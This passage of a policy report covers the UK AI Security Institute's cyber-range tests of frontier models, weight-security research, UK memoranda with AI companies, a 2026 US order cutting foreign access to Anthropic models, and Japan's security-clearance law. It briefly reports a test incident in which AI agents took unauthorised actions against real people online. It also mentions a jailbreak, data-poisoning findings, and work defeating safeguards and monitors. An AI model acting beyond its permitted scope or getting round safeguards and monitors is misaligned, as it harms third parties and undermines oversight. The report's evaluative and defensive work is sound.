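The institute's early cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into software to find a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry out many steps in sequence without help.

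One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company with weak defences and an entry point that the designers planted deliberately. The attack has 32 steps and takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to finish, which led the institute to conclude that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A later version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had completed, in 3 of 10,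 according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Ministers used the first Mythos result to warn the rest of the economy. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked every company to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the NCSC's advice and sign up to its free warning service. They acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against ordinary attacks. The letter contained no separate advice for AI developers, although they have more to lose than most of the companies it addressed.

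The letter also stated that the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's own, narrower measurement estimates the length, in hours of human expert work, of the cyber tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 the institute found that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks become about six times longer in a year, compared with nearly three times at the older estimate of eight months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The measurement supports the ministers' alarm about hacking, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving at other tasks.

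#### Zero Energy

The institute next spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulation of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sets of systems for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software on individual machines, and a dedicated computer for administrators, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The American firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security.

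Each model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a login. Its only instruction was to gain control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, in a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range to last much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

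The result is weaker evidence about breaking in than about what an intruder can do once inside, because a misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from within the network and skip the outer defences. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it, and the designers had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. But a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute regards the results as a minimum and plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

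The AI Security Institute stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. They come closer to showing what a thief could do with stolen weights. Open-weight models may eventually give attackers similar abilities without a theft. The institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by the middle of 2027.

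AI developers have sensitive research to protect, and Zero Energy suggests that some of the work of the thousand-specialist attacker RAND describes may soon cost a few hundred dollars. The NCSC argued more broadly in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of advanced models changes the risks for all organisations.

### Protecting model weights

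The institute's work on theft is newer and much smaller in what it has made public. In January 2026 the science department, AISI and the NCSC announced a joint research programme on the computing systems that developers use to train and run advanced models. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information from companies and researchers, lists four things that a successful attack could involve:

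- theft of models, including their weights
- exposure of sensitive data that an AI system processes
- changes to a system's behaviour, or disruption of its service
- damage to security caused by AI agents acting on their own

The programme may explore eight areas of research. In a data centre that used methods from all of them, the developer might keep the weights encrypted in storage. Before a machine could load them, it would have to provide evidence that its hardware and software match an approved configuration, a check known as attestation. The machine would then receive the key and use confidential computing to decrypt the weights inside a protected part of the chip, where even the data centre's administrators can't read them. Further controls would limit how software can use the weights and confirm that nobody has swapped or altered them.

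A strict gateway, which the government calls a cross-domain solution, separates these machines from less trusted networks. It lets customers' questions in and short answers out, but blocks files of several terabytes. Monitoring software watches the very fast connections between chips, which ordinary security tools can barely monitor. Records from the whole system help investigators reconstruct an attack. Advanced cryptography can allow some calculations on data without decrypting it. The last area of research deals with attackers who query the model to extract information about it or its data.

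Together these methods would make it much harder for an intruder or a dishonest administrator to copy the weights, but they don't address hiring or takeovers.

Encryption and checks can also slow a cluster down, and the government accepts that protection must not undermine performance or availability. Confidential computing has known weaknesses too. An attacker can sometimes infer secrets from side-channels, such as how long a chip takes over a calculation or how much power it draws. In its call, the government asks which methods developers could add to existing data centres and which they would have to build in from the start. It also asks who would buy the improved security, so officials were evidently not certain that developers would pay for it.

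Respondents had until 28 February to send up to five pages of unclassified material. The three bodies planned to use the answers to refine their research priorities and set up technical pilots to compare methods in a controlled environment. The government offered no contracts or funding at that stage and placed no duties on developers. It hopes the programme will make Britain a trusted place to develop advanced AI, so the aim is to attract companies as well as protect those already there.

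Some of the institute's other research also helps developers protect themselves. The institute found in October 2025, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that poisoning training data may be easier for attackers than researchers had believed. In 2026 one of its teams began attacking the monitoring systems that leading companies use internally, to find out what they miss. In October 2026 the institute published its view of the technical practices that leading developers most urgently need.

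### The dispute over the new name

Critics of the 2025 change argued that no government body was responsible any longer for wider harms. A model that ranks women's job applications below men's can hurt many people without helping any criminal or foreign state. A body that looks only for security threats would have no reason to test for this bias, even if it had access to the model months before anyone else.

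Defenders replied that the institute would carry on as before under a clearer name. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's claim is hard to reconcile with an announcement that ruled out two subjects, unless the institute had done little work on either.

The institute's own publications suggest that it had no large programme on bias or free speech before the change. Its *Updates on AISI's work* page lists its blog posts since February 2024. Most posts from the year before the change concern testing methods, safety cases, partnerships and the institute's own progress, and none of the titles or summaries mentions bias or free speech. The list covers only what the institute chose to publish there, but a large programme on discrimination would probably have appeared in it.

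Since then, the institute has also studied subjects outside national security and crime, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, how much it raises productivity at work, why models flatter their users, and whether they identify themselves as AI when asked. It has expanded its research on models that act against their developers' intentions, and by February 2026 the Alignment Project, a funding programme for such research, had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects. The institute has also published the promised work on crime, including studies of fraud and an approach to preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

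The defenders are therefore mostly right about continuity, but the critics are right that bias disappeared from the plans, and the list contains no later post devoted to it. Britain gave up a commitment from 2023 that the institute had barely begun to fulfil in public. That is still a loss, because the institute has since gained the staff and access it would have needed to test for bias.

By October 2026, debate about the institute had shifted from what it studies to its powers. Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with developments in the US and China, but has to be cautious as calls for regulation grow louder.

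### Access without legal powers

AISI relies on developers' permission to test their models. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and memoranda of understanding set out some of these relationships.

In return, the institute helps companies find and fix weaknesses before a model reaches the public. In February 2026 it published an automated method of defeating even the strongest safeguards against misuse, which companies would rather learn about from the institute than from a criminal. The institute can call on the NCSC, whose knowledge of real attacks developers could not buy. The institute's findings also carry more weight than a company's own. For example, its results supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on OpenAI's scale.

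Companies probably also have political reasons to cooperate. The British government is a potential customer, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day it announced the institute's new name. A developer that cooperates can also argue that a law requiring tests is unnecessary, and a refusal would strengthen the case for one.

Giving the institute access carries some risk for the companies, because it has had security problems of its own. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* describes a cyber challenge in July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out most of the unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol the rest. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and strengthened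 its test systems, but acknowledged in October that work remained. Testers can use a model through a connection to the developer's servers without holding its weights, which limits what a breach at the institute would expose.

When the institute finds a weakness, it can tell the company, suggest a remedy, test it and publish the results. It can warn the NCSC and ministers, as it did before the open letter in April. Its directors can also address the prime minister directly, and at the end of November 2026 they published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But the institute can't order a company to repair a model, delay its release or improve the security of its weights, and it can't fine a company that ignores its advice. Companies also decide which models the institute sees, in what form and for how long.

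The GPT-6.2 Astra test shows how little time the institute can have to influence a release. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. On 17 November, OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model and launched it with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber work and extra vetting for customers who wanted fuller access. The institute published its report on 1 December. OpenAI chose the restrictions itself, and if it had chosen weaker ones, the institute could only have objected.

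## The UK's memoranda of understanding with AI companies

British ministers began signing memoranda of understanding with the leading AI developers in 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published three, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They mostly concern the use of AI in public services, science and business. None of them mentions stolen models, espionage or foreign takeovers, so they do little directly to protect developers. They record what Britain hopes to get from companies it hosts but doesn't control. In June 2026 an American order cut British users off from two of those companies' models, and the memoranda gave ministers no way to object.

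### What the three texts contain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides plan to explore how AI could help people find government information and services, and to continue Anthropic's research with AISI. Anthropic also offers data on how people use its models. The memorandum lists securing the supply chain for advanced AI as one subject for later work, which is the closest any of the three texts comes to protective security.

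DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. It covers more areas, including justice, defence and education, but its terms are looser. Five of its sentences describe things the two sides "may" do, including setting up a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

The most specific is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published in December. It says British scientists will get priority access to DeepMind's scientific models, and DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Unlike the other two texts, it also promises AISI "priority technical access" to DeepMind's most advanced models. But it doesn't define "priority", so DeepMind decides what that means.

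| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Company's main offers | Help with public services; data on AI use; support for start-ups and universities | Help with AI in government and business; possible work on infrastructure | Priority access to scientific models; AI for schools and departments; engineering help |
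| Government's main offers | Joint work on public services; British research and data to build on | Joint projects across departments; a possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas chosen for data centres | Joint work on automated laboratories and scientific datasets |
| Security and information sharing | Continued research with AISI; securing the AI supply chain | Possible new information-sharing programme with AISI | Priority access for AISI; exchanges on capabilities and risks; work on cyber resilience |
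| Legal status | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding; no financial commitments |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Review | None | None | None |

DeepMind signed a separate memorandum with AISI. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes it as covering basic research on safety and security. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*, the memorandum gives AISI access to the company's proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports.

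The government promises little in the memoranda. For instance, it doesn't commit to warning the companies about spies. It mainly offers them a chance to work with the British public sector. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. Anthropic described the project as building on its memorandum.

### Why a memorandum, and what happens if it fails

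A contract would have needed a defined service, a price and usually a competition between suppliers, which would have been difficult to arrange for a promise to explore uses of a technology that changes every few months. Legislation would have taken longer, and Parliament would have had to decide which models AISI could demand to see, and when. A law would also have been hard to enforce against a company that keeps its weights abroad and could respond by delaying or cancelling the release of its models in Britain. Ministers had another reason to avoid compulsion because they were trying to attract these companies.

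A memorandum also leaves the government free to deal with rivals. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* pointed out that ministers who had signed with OpenAI could still accept an offer from Anthropic, which they did.

This flexibility leaves neither side with a remedy if the other stops cooperating. The texts contain no penalties, notice periods or procedures for settling disputes. If DeepMind stopped showing AISI its models before release, AISI could test only what ordinary customers can use. Ministers could complain publicly, work more closely with a competitor, or legislate. They probably couldn't mark down Google's bids for government work, because under the memorandum taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition.

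Cooperation therefore depends a good deal on the people involved, who change. Kyle had left the technology post by the time his successor, Liz Kendall, signed with DeepMind. The AI minister's October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), came from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DeepMind's agreement is at least with the Crown, which outlasts any one department, and someone will have to decide whether to renew it when it expires.

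### Criticisms and the government's answers

Ministers don't need Parliament's approval to sign a non-binding text, so MPs had no vote on any of the three memoranda. They can ask questions afterwards, but the memoranda set no targets and require no reports, so MPs have little to measure the results against. Engadget called the OpenAI agreement nebulous and non-committal.

Other critics worry that the agreements will commit Britain to too much in practice. These critics called the government's July 2025 deal with Google "dangerously naive", according to DESIblitz (2025), and warned that the public sector could come to rely on technology companies that politicians would then find harder to regulate. Engadget similarly wrote that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools may be more inclined to favour the company.

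The government's main answer to these concerns is that all three memoranda leave future purchasing decisions open. The DeepMind memorandum adds that neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in procurement. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism in awarding contracts, but it doesn't address the conflict between buying from a company and assessing its models. If AISI found a serious flaw in Claude, the government would have to decide how strongly to warn the public about a model whose developer also supplies the assistant on the government's website. AISI has published unflattering results about leading models, which is some reassurance, but the pressure to play down flaws will grow as more services depend on these models.

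Ministers also reply that voluntary agreements don't rule out laws. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control, though the memoranda don't commit them to this. The government was considering new measures on AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and said it would work out the details with parliamentarians. The bill's main purpose is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

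### Asking companies to help defend the country

At the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 22 April 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, called on the leading AI companies to develop national cyber defences jointly with the state. Until then the government had asked them for help with research and public services. Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, argued that Britain couldn't protect its most important networks just by buying finished products. The government would contribute classified intelligence about attackers, and the companies would contribute their engineers and speed. He also welcomed OpenAI's choice of Britain for its first permanent base outside the US and Anthropic's plan to make room for 800 employees in the country.

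The project that followed, Cyber Shield, would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across the country, and to detect and contain break-ins. The head of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, announced in May that her agency had drawn up a blueprint, and the NCSC published the plan on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

If a hospital left a faulty server open to the internet, a national scan would find it and a "red" agent would test whether an attacker could get in. A "blue" agent would then repair the fault or isolate the server. The hospital would control the agents on its own network, but they would share their findings with agents elsewhere, so that a power company with the same server could fix it before an attack. If criminals were already using the flaw, an automated system could block their web addresses nationally.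 The NCSC admits that the project faces "significant delivery challenges" and needs partners from the AI industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

The government doesn't appear to have named any AI company that has joined. The 60 founding signatories announced on the same day belong to a separate scheme, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, in which organisations promise basic measures such as making their boards responsible for cyber security. DeepMind had already agreed in its memorandum to explore AI for national cyber resilience, but that is a much smaller commitment than building the Shield. The Cabinet Office credits the government's own pilots of advanced AI with helping to identify and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

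In October, HM Treasury allocated £60 million to the Shield, including a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security firms (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Another £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, noted that the Treasury did not say when the tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight.

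Some security professionals doubt that the Shield addresses the right problem. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse told SecurityWeek that most organisations breached today have failed at basics such as updates and access control. Michael Adjei of Illumio, another security firm, added that many essential services run on old equipment that they can't update at the speed of an AI agent. The Shield would help with the first problem by finding missed updates, but an agent can't repair a machine whose manufacturer no longer issues them.

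### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It made Fable widely available but mostly restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as applying "whether inside or outside the United States", so it covered a British engineer living in San Francisco as well as one in London. It also covered Anthropic's own employees if they weren't American, Fortune (2026) reported.

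Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Presumably, it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

The US government's reasons for the order remain unclear. Anthropic said the government had given it no specific details of the security concern, according to a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government didn't publish the order either, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out, so outsiders had to rely on the company's description of it. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, cited reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House then reportedly became worried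 that China could use the model. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, noted instead that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two accounts are compatible, but officials confirmed neither as the reason.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown, but the government had still not explained its actions.

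The interruption was short for British users, who could turn to Anthropic's older models or to another company's. But it came at an awkward time. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) had reported on 10 June that the telecoms company BT was publicly joining Anthropic's cyber security project. It isn't clear whether BT was using either suspended model. Read literally, the order also barred AISI's British testers from using them, and the staff Anthropic was recruiting in London couldn't use their employer's best products.

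A future order could be harder on allies. In June Americans lost access along with everyone else, which gave the administration a reason to end the restriction quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and American customers would have little reason to complain.

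### Relying on developers that another state controls

*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, examined how much agency middle powers have when a few companies decide who gets models with advanced cyber skills. It argued that such models might repair weak networks much faster than human teams, but could also make attacks far more powerful. A country that loses access therefore loses a means of defence, even though attackers may still have a similar model.

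Better drafting of the memoranda wouldn't have preserved British access. A binding contract might have entitled the British government to a refund, but neither a contract nor an Act of Parliament could have obliged Anthropic to break American law. Only the US government could have made an exception for Britain, and the wording that Anthropic quoted contained none for allies, even for the Five Eyes. Australians lost access as well, although the Australian Government (2026) had published its own memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April.

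In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, the British and US governments planned to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" and to bring AISI closer to its American counterpart. That text too is only a memorandum, and the June order stopped an export of the kind it was meant to encourage. Since then, AISI appears to have worked through Washington as well as with the companies. The Cabinet Office said in October that AISI's latest tests followed work with developers and the US government.

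Narayan said in the Treasury's October announcement that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The package included another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, and £18 million for a chip design academy. These sums could help a specialised firm, but the extra £60 million is well below the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, one model from 2023.

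On the same day, the government announced a laboratory that would deepen its reliance on American models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money for the laboratory, which will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccine development. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The laboratory can spend model credits only with the company that gave them, and another order like June's could make them worthless.

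Cyber Shield has the same weakness. The law publisher Conventus Law describes it as a "national, sovereign defence capability", but it is meant to use the most advanced models, and the strongest of those are American. The NCSC could design it to switch between suppliers, which would help if Washington restricted one company but not if it restricted them all. Open-weight models would be safer in this respect, because no government can switch off a copy already running on a British computer. But most of the best ones are Chinese, and the NCSC would have to be very confident in its checks before letting a Chinese model repair a hospital's network.

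## Japan's security clearances for companies and their staff

Japan's Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information lets the government share secrets with companies after checking both the company and the employees who will see them. Parliament passed it in May 2024, and it took effect on 16 May 2025. The Act protects information that the government holds or commissions, so it matters to AI developers mainly when they work with the state. A developer's own model weights and training methods depend on other laws for protection.

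### Why Japan wanted clearances

Japan's 2013 secrecy law already covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024) explains that the law protects only highly sensitive government information, not information of the lower "confidential" grade. Japan therefore had no clearances for economic secrets of that grade, such as the weak points of a power grid.

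Japanese companies without cleared staff could lose their place in bids or joint projects with foreign partners, because governments and their contractors normally show sensitive material only to people whose clearance they recognise. The Japanese government wanted to bring its information security into line with that of Western countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026). KDDI Research's *我が国におけるセキュリティ・クリアランス法制の動向* (2026), a briefing for telecoms companies, treats the law as a way for private firms to join international security arrangements.

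### How a company gets access

Under the *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024; English version from the government's Japanese Law Translation), ministries and agencies designate unpublished information about essential services or critical supplies, including software, as secret if a leak could harm national security. A designation lasts up to five years. They can renew it, normally for no more than 30 years in total, or 60 with the Cabinet's approval. A few subjects, such as intelligence sources, can stay secret for longer.

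A ministry may share this information with a company that needs it for work on national security, such as repairing weaknesses in infrastructure or researching new technology. The company must have suitable facilities and sign a contract that covers who will manage the protection of the information, which employees may handle it, how the company will train them and what secure equipment it will install.

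Each employee then has to consent to a background check, which officials normally carry out on the prime minister's behalf. It covers seven subjects:

- links to espionage, sabotage or terrorism, including the names, birth dates, nationalities and addresses of close relatives and anyone else in the household
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug abuse
- mental disorders
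- drinking habits
- debts and other finances

Officials can question the employee's acquaintances and ask public or private bodies for records. The ministry sharing the information makes the final decision. A clearance lasts ten years, but the ministry must reassess the employee sooner if doubts arise.

An employee who deliberately leaks the information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ¥5 million (roughly $30,000), or both. The same maximum applies to anyone who obtains it by theft, hacking, deception or threats in order to benefit a foreign country. A careless leak by an employee carries up to one year in prison or a fine of ¥300,000. Employees must keep the information secret even after changing jobs, and leaking it is an offence even when done abroad. A court can also fine the company up to ¥5 million for a deliberate leak connected with its business.

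### No companies in the first year

*重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (Cabinet Office, 2026), Japan's first annual report on the law, covers 16 May to 31 December 2025. Nine ministries and agencies made 20 designations in that period and lifted one. The subjects included encryption for Japan's navigation satellites, radio frequencies used by American forces, and weak points in the supply of important imports. The foreign ministry designated information on quantum technology from a foreign government, so allies were sharing at least some sensitive technical material with Japanese officials.

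Ministries requested 217 background checks, all on officials, but had completed only 18 clearances by the end of the year. They approved no companies, so nobody in private industry could use the new system to win work with a foreign partner.

The law was new, and ministries evidently dealt with their own staff first, but an expert who advised on the report still wanted the government to examine why companies were absent. Possible reasons included poor publicity, the cost of secure facilities, and ministries having little they wanted to share. Another expert worried that ministries would set different standards, which official guidelines allow. A company working with two ministries might then have to meet two sets of requirements. Figures for 2026 are due in next year's report.

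### What protects a developer's own technology

The clearance law's main limit is that it protects secrets the state already holds and decides to share. Mondaq's *Cabinet decision on the bill to establish a security clearance system* describes clearances as a check on people who need access to government information. A ministry can also designate the expected results of research that a company has agreed to do for it, but it can't use the law to protect weights or methods that a developer has created for its own business. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, have laws that protect listed technologies that companies themselves hold.

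A Japanese developer relies mainly on trade-secret law, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. It covers information that is useful, not publicly known and managed as a secret. The last condition is stricter than in Britain, where the owner need not have protected the secret. The law might not cover a start-up's weights if every employee can download them and they aren't marked confidential. A thief faces up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for leaking a state secret under the clearance law. Prosecutors don't have to link the theft to a foreign state. In the United States, the espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, were overturned because of the difficulty of showing such a link.

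Police have used this law against suspected foreign agents. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *外国代理人の届出制度、警察庁が要件案* (2026) describes two cases the National Police Agency presented to a government panel. In one, a member of a Russian mission, apparently an intelligence officer, used a false name and nationality to approach a company employee in the street and ask for documents. Police acted on that case in 2026. In the other, from 2020, an employee of a telecoms-related company tried to stop supplying secrets, and the person who wanted them replied, "I know the apartment building you live in."

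Export controls can apply even when the technology stays in Japan. A company needs a licence to share listed technology with a non-resident, but foreigners who work in Japan generally count as residents. Since May 2022 the trade ministry has also required a licence to share it with some residents under strong foreign influence, including Japanese citizens. This covers people who work under contract to a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. A developer therefore usually needs no licence to discuss its methods with a Chinese or American engineer who lives in Tokyo and works only for the developer. The controls cover only listed technologies, chosen mostly for their military uses, so many methods for training a commercial language model probably fall outside them.

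The trade ministry added an early-warning system at the end of 2024. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2026), from a Japanese centre that specialises in export controls, explains that a buyer may turn civilian technology to military use years later, and that the seller can't take knowledge back. Companies must therefore report certain deals, such as investing in a foreign company or having it manufacture their product, before they sign a contract. The ministry can then require a licence if it sees a risk. The technologies that CISTEC (2025) names as examples reflect Japan's strengths in manufacturing. They are materials, components and devices, including carbon-fibre ingredients, battery parts and endoscopes, and none is an AI method.

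Since May 2024, Japan has also been able to keep patent applications secret under Chapter V of its *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022). The Patent Office passes applications in certain sensitive fields to the Cabinet Office, and officials can stop publication if they decide it would endanger national security. The inventor then needs permission to use the invention, and the government compensates them for losses. The system is of little use to a developer with a new training method, who can avoid publication by not applying for a patent.

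The government has more leverage over companies it funds. A government expert panel (2024), in *経済安全保障上の重要技術に関する技術流出防止策についての提言*, recommended measures against technology leaks in research that the state commissions or subsidises. It considered universities, which expect to publish their results, separately from companies that intend to turn results into products. Grant conditions can cover the methods that the clearance law leaves out, and a company that breaks the conditions normally risks having to repay the grant. But they bind only companies that take the money, and a developer with rich private investors may not need it.

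### A company with both kinds of secret

Suppose a Tokyo company with 80 employees trains its own language model and joins a government project to defend the power grid with AI. The trade ministry wants to give the company a designated file on weaknesses in the grid's control systems. The company sets up a secure room, signs the contract and proposes six engineers for clearance. Five consent and are cleared, while the sixth refuses and continues to work on the commercial model.

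The five engineers use the file to build an AI agent that looks for intruders. The company should keep this agent separate from its commercial products because the law also covers objects that embody designated information, and a model trained on the file could arguably be one. The ministry may also have designated the project's expected findings in advance, in which case the company must hand them over on request.

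The clearance law applies if one of the engineers sells the grid file, but not if the engineer sells the weights of the commercial model. A case over the weights depends partly on whether the company managed them as a secret. If the engineer resigns and joins a foreign competitor, the clearance law forbids the engineer to reveal what was in the file, but it doesn't restrict the move or the use of general skills learned while training models.

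The company also cannot use the clearance system to vet the people who guard its weights, because the government checks only employees who will handle designated information. If one of the six engineers had failed the check, the company couldn't lawfully have used that result to remove the engineer's access to the commercial model, because the law allows employers to use results only to protect designated information. Japan has the staff and procedures for the government-standard checks that RAND's researchers thought developers might need, but for good privacy reasons it doesn't allow developers to use them for this purpose.

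### Privacy and the right to refuse

When the system began, critics warned that the checks could be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, according to Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations had opposed the plan before parliament passed it. Questions about mental illness, alcohol and debt are intrusive, and relatives have no say over the details officials collect about them. Questions about relatives' nationality could also deter foreign researchers, on whom AI developers often depend, although the law doesn't restrict clearances to Japanese citizens.

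Consent is a weak protection if refusing could damage an employee's career, so the government limits what employers may do with a refusal. They may use it only to protect designated information, which means they can deny the employee access to that information but can't dismiss them or reduce their bonus for refusing. Employees who fail the check normally receive the reasons and can complain in writing, and the law forbids anyone to punish them for complaining. However, the law sets no criminal penalty for an employer that misuses a result or a refusal. A small company whose only large customer is the government may also have no other work for an employee without clearance.

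Three officials refused to be checked in 2025. The Nuclear Regulation Authority mistakenly included the name and birth date of one person who had refused in a list it sent to the Cabinet Office, which had no right to the information. The Cabinet Office disclosed the mistake and reminded all other agencies of the rules. Its expert advisers asked it to confirm that the person had suffered no disadvantage. The numbers are too small to show how freely people can refuse, and the system hasn't yet been tested in the harder case of private employees whose managers want a contract.

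### New intelligence bodies and a planned anti-espionage law

Japan began a wider reform in 2026. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, in *【概要】国家情報会議設置法案*, summarised a bill for a National Intelligence Council, chaired by the prime minister, and a National Intelligence Bureau to support it. Ministries must give the council relevant information, including on foreign espionage. Yeung and Asada (2026), in *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here's why*, reported in July that the change was controversial and created Japan's first centralised intelligence body since the Second World War. James D. J. Brown, in The Straits Times' *Will Japan finally shed its reputation as a spy paradise?* (2026), called it a first step, with many challenges remaining. Better coordination might help officials warn an AI developer that a foreign service is targeting its staff, but it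 doesn't strengthen the law against stealing model weights.

An anti-espionage bill could do more, and the government hopes to submit one as early as spring 2027. According to *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026), a Jiji Press report, it would require people who collect information or try to influence politics for a foreign government to register. The draft that police presented on 20 November is narrower. People would have to notify the authorities only if they met three conditions:

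1. They act on a foreign government's instructions or request, or under an agreement with it.
2. They aim to benefit that government by influencing Japanese elections or policy.
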